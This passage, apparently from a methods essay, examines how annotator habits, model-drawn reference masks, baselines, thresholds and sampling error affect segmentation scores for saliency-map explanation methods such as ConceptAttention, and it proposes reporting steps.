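| SAM 2.1 regions picked by a language model that sees images | 0.378 | 0.407 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Random pixels | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.242 | 0.225 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column and against the fifth reference. The calculation with the filled hole would predict this, since most of the methods are far apart and none had learned any of these experts' preferences; the trained ones learned from a fourth person's masks. The gaps between methods were less stable. The U-Net that was not given the label beat the average mask by 0.7 points on Expert 2's masks and by 5.1 on Expert 3's, so a slightly weaker U-Net could have won or lost depending on who drew the reference.

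The five references may also share a bias, because all three experts started from regions that SAM 2 had proposed. In 62% of cases, the log recorded no changes to a region's shape. Dadras and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they have not checked it with masks drawn from scratch.

SegFormer's Dice score is about 25 points higher than that of the method that picks SAM 2.1 regions nearest the average mask. But their scores are almost equal on boundary F1, which measures how much of the predicted edge lies within two pixels of the reference edge and vice versa: 0.43 for SegFormer and 0.44 for the SAM-based method. The SAM-based method usually picks the wrong regions, but it seems to make up the difference by drawing edges almost exactly as the reference does. SegFormer's edges may also just be blurry, so the scores only hint at this.

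These experiments rescored segmentation models, and saliency maps may behave differently. Most explanation methods never train on masks, so they cannot learn an annotator's habits as a detector can, but their maps can still match those habits by accident. A map made of 16-pixel patches cannot show the gap in a mug's handle, so it loses nothing when the annotator has filled the gap, while a finer map that leaves the gap open loses points. Redrawn masks would therefore be most likely to reorder two explanation methods that score within a point or two of each other and produce maps of different resolution. ConceptAttention's nine-point lead over the method of Chefer and colleagues on ImageNet-Segmentation is much larger than any lead that COCO-ReM overturned, although the measures and images are different.

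### SAM 2 as an annotator

Researchers could have a model draw the reference masks instead of people. Kimhi and colleagues tested this by giving SAM 2 four kinds of prompt on COCO photographs. The first two columns of scores compare SAM 2's masks with LVIS's. The last two give the scores of a ResNet-50 detector trained on each set of masks and tested on the LVIS-based ones.

| Training masks | Mask IoU | Boundary IoU | Mask AP | Boundary AP |
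|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's annotators | 0.823 | 0.730 | 30.45 | 17.05 |
| SAM 2, tight box | 0.796 | 0.741 | 30.87 | 18.21 |
| SAM 2, inaccurate box | 0.754 | 0.698 | 28.63 | 16.57 |
| SAM 2, click at the centre | 0.617 | 0.570 | 26.21 | 15.04 |
| SAM 2, click at a random point | 0.585 | 0.546 | 25.00 | 14.23 |

Given a tight bounding box, SAM 2 is about as good as COCO's paid annotators. Its edges are slightly better on average and its overall overlap is slightly worse, which suggests it usually draws a sharp outline but occasionally outlines the wrong thing. Its edges are better than the annotators' on large objects (a Boundary IoU of 0.657 against 0.632) and worse on small ones (0.735 against 0.768).

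The tight boxes came from the reference masks, however, so people had already found every object and settled where it ended. When Kimhi and colleagues made the boxes inaccurate, a quarter of SAM 2's masks for small objects covered more than one and a half times the correct area. With a single click, SAM 2 often outlined only part of an object, such as a person's shirt. (The drop in the detectors' scores is not all SAM 2's doing. The researchers also gave 8% of objects a wrong label in the set with inaccurate boxes, and left out 10% of objects in the set with random clicks.)

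If a benchmark used those masks as its reference, a model that stopped at the collar would beat one that found the whole person.

The tight-box row is also relevant to the doubts about COCO-ReM, whose SAM masks started from boxes too. Detectors trained on these SAM 2 masks had a Boundary AP of 18.21, compared with 17.56 for detectors trained on the LVIS-based masks. The SAM 2 masks also led to higher scores with the other two backbones. People drew the test masks, so if SAM 2's edges were mostly a quirk of the model, training on them should have lowered the score. The comparison slightly favors SAM 2, because more than half of the LVIS-based training masks were COCO's coarse originals.

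### Vision Banana and SAM 3

Annotators used SAM 1 to make the reference masks for the benchmark that accompanies SAM 3, so those masks are already partly a model's work. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) at Google argue that this put their own model, Vision Banana, at a disadvantage. They adapted it from Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and it produces masks as a picture in which each object has its own colour.

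Vision Banana scored 56.0% on pmF1, the benchmark's outline score, and SAM 3 scored 66.1%. The whole deficit is in the masks, because Vision Banana scored slightly higher on deciding whether the object was in the picture (0.84 to 0.82), though a separate language model made that decision for it.

Gabeur and colleagues found individual images in which Vision Banana's masks seemed accurate but scored badly. They describe its masks as "usually slightly smaller" than those made with SAM, and sometimes finer. In one photograph, the model correctly found all 17 painted nails on someone's hands and feet but scored far below SAM 3.

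This is plausible for small objects. Suppose the reference mask for a nail is a square 20 pixels wide, and a model's mask is 1 pixel further in on every side. The IoU is (18 / 20)² = 0.81, which passes seven of the benchmark's ten IoU thresholds. A model that found every nail and drew each one this way would score 70%.

But Gabeur and colleagues have an interest in blaming the references, and they chose the examples themselves. They attribute only "a portion" of the gap to the annotation and do not estimate how large that portion is. They also show plain mistakes by Vision Banana, which merged several post boxes into one object, missed people, and split a crowd into individuals when the phrase was "the crowd". The scores for different parts of the benchmark suggest that mistakes like these matter a great deal:

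| Part of the benchmark | SAM 3 | Vision Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded scenes | 67.7 | 41.2 |
| Food and drink | 67.3 | 64.8 |
| Sports equipment | 73.8 | 68.2 |
| Common Wikipedia concepts | 60.9 | 62.3 |

Vision Banana trails by 26.5 points in crowds but is slightly ahead on the Wikipedia concepts. If SAM-style edges were the main cause, it should trail everywhere. Edges may still explain some of the 26.5 points, because crowds contain small objects, whose scores drop the most from a 1-pixel difference. Enlarging all of Vision Banana's masks by 1 pixel and scoring them again would be an easy way to find out how many.

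SAM 3 also had an advantage because it, unlike Vision Banana, was trained on data from the same project. On Cityscapes, which neither model had trained on, Vision Banana scored 69.9% mIoU and SAM 3 scored 65.2%. This is consistent with SAM 3 doing best on masks like those it was trained on. However, the Cityscapes test was semantic segmentation, which does not penalize merging two cars, so it does not measure Vision Banana's main weakness. Vision Banana also has its own segmentation tendencies, because it learned from masks drawn by another Google model.

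### Checking masks without a reference

When a person's mask and a model's mask differ, *Contrastive Mask Fidelity* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to choose between them. The paper studies aerial and satellite images, whose masks often have simplified outlines or are slightly out of line with the picture. The separate model is RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP for such images, which estimates how well a picture matches each class name in the dataset.

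The method makes two altered copies of the image for each mask. The "keep" copy blurs everything outside the mask, and the "erase" copy blurs everything inside it. The score is

fidelity = probability of the class in the keep copy − probability of the class in the erase copy

For example, suppose an annotator outlined a building but left out one wing, and a segmentation model outlined the whole building. With made-up probabilities, the scores might be:

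| Mask | Keep copy | Erase copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's, without the wing | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Model's, with the wing | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The annotator's mask scores lower because erasing the area it covers leaves part of the building visible. A mask that also covered half the street would, in principle, be penalised in the keep copy, because other classes would become more probable.

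Cao and colleagues compared masks in this way for 10,731 combinations of image and class from ten datasets, using a method built on SAM 3 to produce the competing masks. For buildings, roads, cars and other man-made things, the model's mask scored better in 62% to 85% of cases. For land cover with vague borders, the annotator's mask scored better more often. On a sample of disputed masks, the better-scoring mask matched the majority choice of three annotators, who did not know where the masks came from, 81% of the time. Picking at random would match about 50% of the time.

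RemoteCLIP shares no weights with SAM 3, which makes it a more independent check than another segmentation model would be. But the fidelity score is an insertion and deletion test with RemoteCLIP as the model being explained, so it measures which parts of the image RemoteCLIP relies on, and these may not match the object. If RemoteCLIP recognises cars partly by the car park around them, a mask that includes some tarmac could score higher than a mask of the car alone. RemoteCLIP also processes the image in 14-pixel patches, so moving a mask's edge by a pixel or two would hardly change the score. The test can therefore detect a missing wing, but it could not settle the disagreement over the painted nails.

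Cao and colleagues compare only classes that the annotator marked somewhere in the image. If the annotator overlooked the only car in a picture, the method would leave cars out of the comparison.

Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency*, check masks without using a model to judge them. They used 1,000 CT scans of the arteries around the heart, with vessels marked by experts. A slice straight across a vessel looks much the same in many places and many patients. Zhu and Xu cut out about three million such slices, found pairs that were almost identical, and compared their masks. If a slice's mask disagrees with the masks of most of the slices that closely match it, the mask is probably wrong.

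Zhu and Xu found more errors in vessels that ran at a slant to the scan's three axes. The rate of extreme disagreement was 0.44% for vessels parallel to an axis and 2.24% for the most slanted ones. They attribute this to the annotation software, which shows the scan one flat slice at a time. A vessel that crosses the slice at a right angle appears as a neat circle, while a slanted one appears as a long smear with unclear edges. Very thin vessels also had high error rates.

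This kind of check gives a reviewer two nearly identical pictures with different masks to compare. But it works only on objects that appear repeatedly and look alike, and it detects inconsistency rather than error. It is therefore most likely to miss the annotation habits that can reverse a ranking. If every annotator filled the holes in every pair of scissors, for example, all the masks would agree and none would be flagged.

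Even when a check picks out the right masks, correcting them automatically is risky. Kimhi and colleagues used a trained detector to choose COCO masks for repair and compared the results with LVIS. Replacing the chosen masks with the detector's own improved 51% of them and worsened 45%, and the average Boundary IoU fell from 70.8% to 68.7%. Adjusting only the edges improved 51% and worsened 39%, and the average rose to 71.5%. On masks that the researchers had damaged artificially, the edge-only method improved 83% and worsened 13%, so tests on artificial damage greatly overestimated how well it would correct people's mistakes. For now, these tools are more useful for choosing which masks a person should redraw than for redrawing them.

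## How to report a segmentation score for an explanation

At ten minutes per outline, one person would need more than four months to redraw all 4,276 masks in ImageNet-Segmentation. Redrawing 100 takes about two working days and is often enough to find out whether the masks affect a comparison.

Published tables usually omit information that readers need to interpret the scores. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) and *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) both still threshold attention maps at their mean and score them on ImageNet-Segmentation. The first paper's table has no intervals, trivial baseline or human score. Sarpong and Commey have proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that use explanations. It covers the model, the settings of the explanation method and tests of faithfulness, but no item concerns the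 reference masks.

The table sets out nine steps that would fill this gap. The costs are rough estimates for a benchmark the size of ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Step | Cost | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | A few sentences | Passing off a score for location as evidence about reasons |
| 2. Inspect a random sample of masks and publish the fault rate | 200 masks, two people, a day | Widespread obvious faults in the masks |
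| 3. Have at least two people redraw a subset | 100 images, about 33 hours of drawing | Blaming a method for disagreement between people |
| 4. Score trivial baselines | Minutes of computing | A score that comes from where objects usually are |
| 5. Compute the patch-grid limit | Minutes | Blaming a method for its coarse grid |
| 6. Add a score without a threshold, and one that ignores a strip around the contour | Minutes | A lead that comes from the cut-off or the edges |
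| 7. Give paired intervals over images | Minutes | A lead that comes from the luck of the sample |
| 8. Rescore with a second set of masks | Minutes, after step 3 | A lead that comes from the first annotators' habits |
| 9. Test faithfulness, if the claim is about reasons | Hours or days | A map that has little to do with the model |

### Stating the claim

Helbling and colleagues write that ConceptAttention's maps "precisely locate textual concepts within images", a claim that masks can test. They also write that the maps help explain how a diffusion model "sees" an image. This is closer to a claim about how the model works, and masks are much weaker evidence for it.

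The claim should specify the exact test, because "mIoU on Pascal VOC" can refer to several tests. Helbling and colleagues used 930 images with one class each for their main comparison. Nozawa and colleagues used 1,449 images, many with several classes, and merged all the objects in each image into one foreground, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

A report should also state what information each method received. ConceptAttention receives the name of the object and a list of background words. DINO attention, the next-best method in the table, comes from a vision transformer trained without labels and receives only the photograph. ConceptAttention's lead may therefore come partly from the words it receives.

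Anyone who copies scores from another paper should cite the paper and its version. *RefAM* (2025) takes its competitors' scores from the ConceptAttention paper and repeats that paper's incorrect label, "CLIP", for methods that were run on an ordinary image classifier. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) lists the same scores but names the correct network. The ConceptAttention paper also has more than one version. Helbling and colleagues mention 15 competing methods in the abstract of the conference version and 11 in a preprint.

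### Checking and redrawing the masks

For the inspection, two people look at each sampled mask at full size, without seeing any saliency maps. They record the type of any fault and whether it adds background or leaves out part of the object. If 20 of 200 masks have a fault, the rate in the whole dataset is probably between 7% and 15%. This rate would be much more informative than the single example of a dog's neck in the ConceptAttention paper.

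People who inspect a mask can miss subtle faults, so some masks have to be redrawn from scratch. Two people each outline the object in 100 randomly chosen images, following written rules about holes and about things in front of the object. They should not see the old masks, the maps or each other's work, and they should draw without a segmentation model's suggestions. At ten minutes each, the 200 outlines take 33 hours in total. They would take less than five hours at 80 seconds each, the time COCO's workers spent per mask, but they would probably be as coarse as COCO's.

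The human agreement level from these masks has to use the same measure as the method's score. If the method's score is a two-class mIoU, a human IoU for the object alone would understate human agreement by comparison.

### Baselines that ignore the model

A random heatmap is a weak baseline. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and tried to explain its outputs with heatmaps. They tested the heatmaps on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region. The reference mask was the region they had asked the tool to change, so no annotator drew it.

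They included three trivial baselines: random noise, a blob in the centre, and a map of the edges in the photograph. The table compares these with two explanation methods. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the detector's output changes. The region ensemble, which Kuturin and colleagues designed, combines three maps based on patches of similar pixels. The last column shows how much more the detector's output fell in a deletion test than it did with a random map.

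| Map | Pointing game | Average precision | Share of relevance inside mask | Deletion, advantage over random (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.168 | |
| Centred blob | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
| Edge map | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) |

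In the pointing game, occlusion scores 0.605, which is well above the random map but below the 0.650 that the edge map scores without using the detector. The region ensemble matches the centred blob on average precision. In the deletion test, both explanation methods clearly beat the random map, but the blob and the edge map do not.

Kuturin and colleagues accept a method only if the whole 95% interval for its lead over the best trivial baseline lies above zero. This rule is sensible for localisation scores too. Reports should also give the lead by object size, because a large object nearly always covers the centre. The region ensemble beat the blob on the 58 photographs with small edits (0.336 to 0.290) and lost on the 8 with the largest (0.743 to 0.925), though these groups are small and their scores have no intervals.

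They also counted how many usable maps each method produced. RISE, a well-known method, had the highest score in the pointing game, 0.800, but only 5 of its 200 maps had any positive values to score. Another method returned a blank map for every image because it was incompatible with their software. An average over only the usable maps would hide both problems.

The ConceptAttention table has no trivial baseline, although most images in ImageNet-Segmentation show a single central object. Suppose a dog fills 30 of 100 pixels, and the baseline is a centred blob that covers 36 pixels, 24 of them on the dog. The blob's IoU is 24 / 42 = 0.57 for the dog and 58 / 76 = 0.76 for the background, so its two-class mIoU is 0.67. That would beat ten of the twelve methods in the table. On the real images, a blob would probably score lower, since many objects are small or off-centre, but we can't tell how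 much lower from the published scores. Running this baseline would take a few minutes. The blob's size should be chosen using other images, so that it isn't fitted to the test set.

Another useful baseline is to score each map against the mask of a different photograph. This keeps the method's general bias toward certain positions but removes the effect of the particular image's content. It would be worth trying on DINOv2, a successor to DINO. When Nozawa and colleagues averaged DINOv2's attention maps over ImageNet's validation images, most of the attention lay around the centre. If DINOv2's mIoU of 63.67% fell only to 60% with swapped masks, most of the score would come from position.

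Some evidence already suggests that ConceptAttention does more than find the middle of the picture. Helbling and colleagues also tested it on Pascal VOC images with several classes, where each patch has to get the right label and marking the centre doesn't show which class is there. ConceptAttention reached an mIoU of 51.39%, compared with 38.10% for the CLIP-based method of Gandelsman and colleagues.

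### The grid, the threshold and the contour

Every method in a table needs its own patch-grid limit, because the grids differ. Helbling and colleagues label one row "DINO ViT". *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* gives the same scores for that row and identifies the network as ViT-S/8, which has 8-pixel patches. On a 224-pixel image, this network produces 784 values. Several other rows use an image classifier with 16-pixel patches, which produces 196.

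The limits on Pascal VOC were above 90% for both patch sizes before the photograph was shrunk. DINO's 69.44% is far below this, so the grid can explain only a small part of its shortfall.

Comparing mIoU with mAP, which needs no threshold, shows that the threshold matters more. Flux cross-attention, the third method in the table, uses the same network as ConceptAttention but takes its map from the attention between the prompt's words and the image patches.

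| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation, mAP | Pascal VOC, mIoU | Pascal VOC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 |
| DINO attention | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | 88.90 |
| Flux cross-attention | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 |

ConceptAttention leads DINO in mIoU by 1.6 points on ImageNet-Segmentation and 12.1 points on Pascal VOC. In mAP, its lead is larger on ImageNet-Segmentation (4.3 points) than on Pascal VOC (1.3 points). On both datasets, DINO scores higher than Flux cross-attention in mIoU but lower in mAP.

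On Pascal VOC, the three methods rank pixels about equally well, and much of ConceptAttention's lead seems to depend on where the mean falls. An experiment by Helbling and colleagues supports this. Without the step that turns each patch's results into shares, ConceptAttention's mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation dropped from 71.04% to 64.95%, below DINO's, while its mAP dropped only from 90.45% to 88.39%, still above DINO's. The step may be a good idea, but it changes how the values spread as well as how they rank.

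Which method ranks first can also depend on the measure. On ImageNet-Segmentation, the method in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* scored slightly below ConceptAttention on mIoU (70.20%) but well above it on mAP (94.29%).

If a threshold is unavoidable, because the map will be used to cut out objects for example, it helps to try several. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports a lead at three cut-offs, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which makes it less likely that one convenient choice produced the result. (The test used only 100 generated images, and a segmentation model made the masks.)

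A segmentation score can change substantially with the set-up. In 2026, Baniecki and colleagues re-ran ConceptAttention with extra object names in the word list and other changes, such as an empty prompt. Its mIoU on single-object Pascal VOC images was 0.645, about 12 points below the original. This drop is larger than many gaps between published methods, and it puts ConceptAttention about level with the 64.33% that Helbling and colleagues reported for DINO. The mAP fell by only 2.4 points, to 0.878.

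Baniecki and colleagues then averaged the map over many subsets of the word list, and the mIoU rose to 0.768 with the same network and images. The network therefore still represented the objects when the score was lower. Reports of a ConceptAttention score should include the word list, and preferably a second score from a different list.

The score that excludes the contour reduces the penalty for coarse edges. The evaluator leaves out every pixel within a certain distance of the reference outline and computes IoU on the rest. In a 224-pixel image with a centred 112-pixel square, excluding a strip that extends 8 pixels to either side of the outline leaves 96² = 9,216 of the square's 12,544 pixels. The best map on a grid of 16-pixel patches has an IoU of 0.79 when all pixels are counted and 1 when the strip is excluded.

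If a method keeps its lead on the remaining pixels, errors near the outline did not cause it, but if the lead disappears, it came from the part of the image where the masks are least reliable. The strip should be wide enough to cover most of the distance between the two people's redrawn outlines. However, it can remove thin objects entirely. A strip that reaches 5 pixels inward removes an arm 10 pixels wide, so the table should also include the share of object pixels that remain.

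### Sampling error and systematic error

Both methods in a comparison are scored on the same photographs, so the natural quantity is the difference between their scores on each image. If the differences have a standard deviation of s and there are n images, the standard error of the mean difference is

standard error = s / √n

Helbling and colleagues do not report s, the standard deviation of the per-image score differences. If we assume it is 0.15, the standard error over 4,276 images is 0.15 / 65.4 = 0.0023, or 0.23 points. The 95% interval for ConceptAttention's 1.6-point lead over DINO would then run from about 1.15 to 2.05 points, so sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain the lead. With the same s, the standard error on the 930 Pascal VOC images would be 0.49 points, and the lead of 12.1 points is more than twenty times that.

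The formula is only approximate when a paper sums pixel counts over all images before dividing, as Baniecki and colleagues do. In that case, one draws 4,276 test images at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two pooled scores. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Related images should be resampled together when computing an interval for the score. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs of 217 scenes, and resampling whole scenes instead of single photographs widened their intervals by 5% to 64%. ImageNet-Segmentation has about ten images per category, so resampling whole categories would show whether one method's lead over another depends on a few kinds of object.

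An interval over images also leaves out the variation that comes from retraining the model. Nozawa and colleagues' version of DINOv2 scored 63.93% with one extra loss term and 63.67% without it. With the same assumed standard deviation, this difference of 0.26 points is within sampling error, and training the same model again might move the score further. They sensibly call the two results comparable. Adding both of their loss terms gave 67.29%, which sampling error would not explain.

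None of this accounts for faults in the masks. Suppose a fifth of the masks in ImageNet-Segmentation have a fault that favours ConceptAttention over DINO by 8 points each. The faults alone would produce a lead of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. Quadrupling the number of images would halve the interval but not change the 1.6 points. The faults could equally favour DINO and hide a larger lead for ConceptAttention. For faults to explain the lead on Pascal VOC, every mask would have to favour ConceptAttention by about 12 points, which is hard to believe.

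The redrawn masks can measure this error, although 100 images are too few to compare the methods directly. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the lead on 100 images would be uncertain by about 3 points either way. The trick is to use them only to measure how much the lead changes when the masks change:

corrected lead = lead on all images, old masks + average change in lead on the redrawn images

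Replacing the old masks with new ones leaves the maps and most of each mask unchanged, so the change in the lead should vary much less from image to image than the lead itself. If the standard deviation of that change were 0.03, 100 images would give a standard error of 0.3 points. If the lead over DINO shrank by 0.9 points on average, the corrected lead would be 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 points. Combining the two standard errors gives √(0.23² + 0.30²) = 0.38 points, so the 95% interval would run from about zero to 1.4, and a lead that had looked secure would be in doubt.

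If two people redraw the mask for each image, the corrected lead should be calculated separately for each person's masks. If it is positive for one person and negative for the other, the ranking depends on whose judgement one accepts. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but both could have made the same mistake as the original annotators.

Helbling and colleagues compared versions of their method on ImageNet-Segmentation, the same images they used to test it. Letting the word vectors exchange information, for example, raised the mIoU from 61.96% to 71.04%. A gain of 9 points is too large to be luck, but a series of smaller choices made on the test images can gradually fit a method to the masks' faults. Choosing the settings on half of the images and reporting the score on the other half avoids this with almost no extra work.

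### Rescaling between a baseline and people

With a trivial baseline and a human agreement level in hand, it is tempting to put the score on a scale from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (method − baseline) / (human agreement − baseline)

This has some appeal, because a two-class mIoU of 35% can be worthless, and a reader who does not know that will misread the raw number. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose two people agree at 92% on ImageNet-Segmentation. Neither this figure nor the baselines in the table were measured.

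| Baseline's mIoU | ConceptAttention | DINO attention |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (all background) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 45% (a poor blob) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 65% (a good blob) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

ConceptAttention leads DINO by 1.6 points of mIoU whichever baseline is used, but its rescaled score is 5% higher than DINO's with the weakest baseline and 36% higher with the strongest. An author can therefore choose a weak baseline to make every method look good, or a strong one to make a small lead look large.

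The upper end of the scale is even less reliable, because human agreement is not a strict upper bound. Where people disagree a lot, the denominator becomes tiny. If the baseline were 60% and the human level 66%, ConceptAttention's 71.04% would be rescaled to 1.84. If the human level were uncertain by 2 points either way, the rescaled score could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8. A reader might well take a score above 1 to mean that the maps are better than people.

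Rescaling does not change the order of methods on one dataset or remove any systematic error. It can change the order in an average over several datasets, because a dataset with a small denominator gets a large weight. The raw scores for the method, the baseline and the people contain the same information and are harder to misuse. A rescaled score is acceptable beside them if the baseline is the strongest one tested.

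### When the claim is about reasons

Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability, and a check that the maps change when someone randomises the model's weights or its training labels. For a classifier, a deletion test is an obvious measure of faithfulness. The test should use more than one kind of filling, because on an earlier version of Kuturin and colleagues' detector, filling the deleted regions with an average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of their own region methods' advantage. That version also called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat the random one, whereas 12 of 17 did on the final version. A report on the maps should therefore include how well the model did on the test images.

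The test also has to use the same model and the same maps as the segmentation score. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* shows that hiding the patches it ranks highest lowers classifiers' accuracy faster than hiding random patches, which supports the ranking on those classifiers. But the paper computes its segmentation scores using Flux and reads the attention differently, so the test provides little evidence about those scores.

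For ConceptAttention, it is unclear what to delete. The first step in Sarpong and Commey's checklist is to identify the number the explanation is meant to account for, such as the score for "dog". Flux has no such number because it makes pictures, and ConceptAttention's word vectors cannot influence those pictures. To claim that Flux relied on the highlighted patches to draw the dog, one would have to alter those patches inside the network and show that this changes the dog more than altering an equally large blob in the centre does. Without such an experiment, one should claim only that the explanation locates the dog.

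### Sentences for a results section

For ConceptAttention's comparison with DINO, a results section could read as follows. The letters stand for numbers that nobody has published.

> ConceptAttention reached a two-class mIoU of 71.0% on 4,276 ImageNet-Segmentation images when given the object's name and the word list in the appendix. On the same images, DINO attention reached 69.4% (paired difference 1.6 points, 95% interval A to B) and a centred blob reached C%.

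> Two people who had not seen the maps redrew 100 randomly chosen masks and agreed with each other at D%. Correcting for the new masks changed the difference to E points (95% interval F to G).

> These scores measure how well the maps locate a named object, and we did not test whether Flux relies on the highlighted patches when it generates an image.
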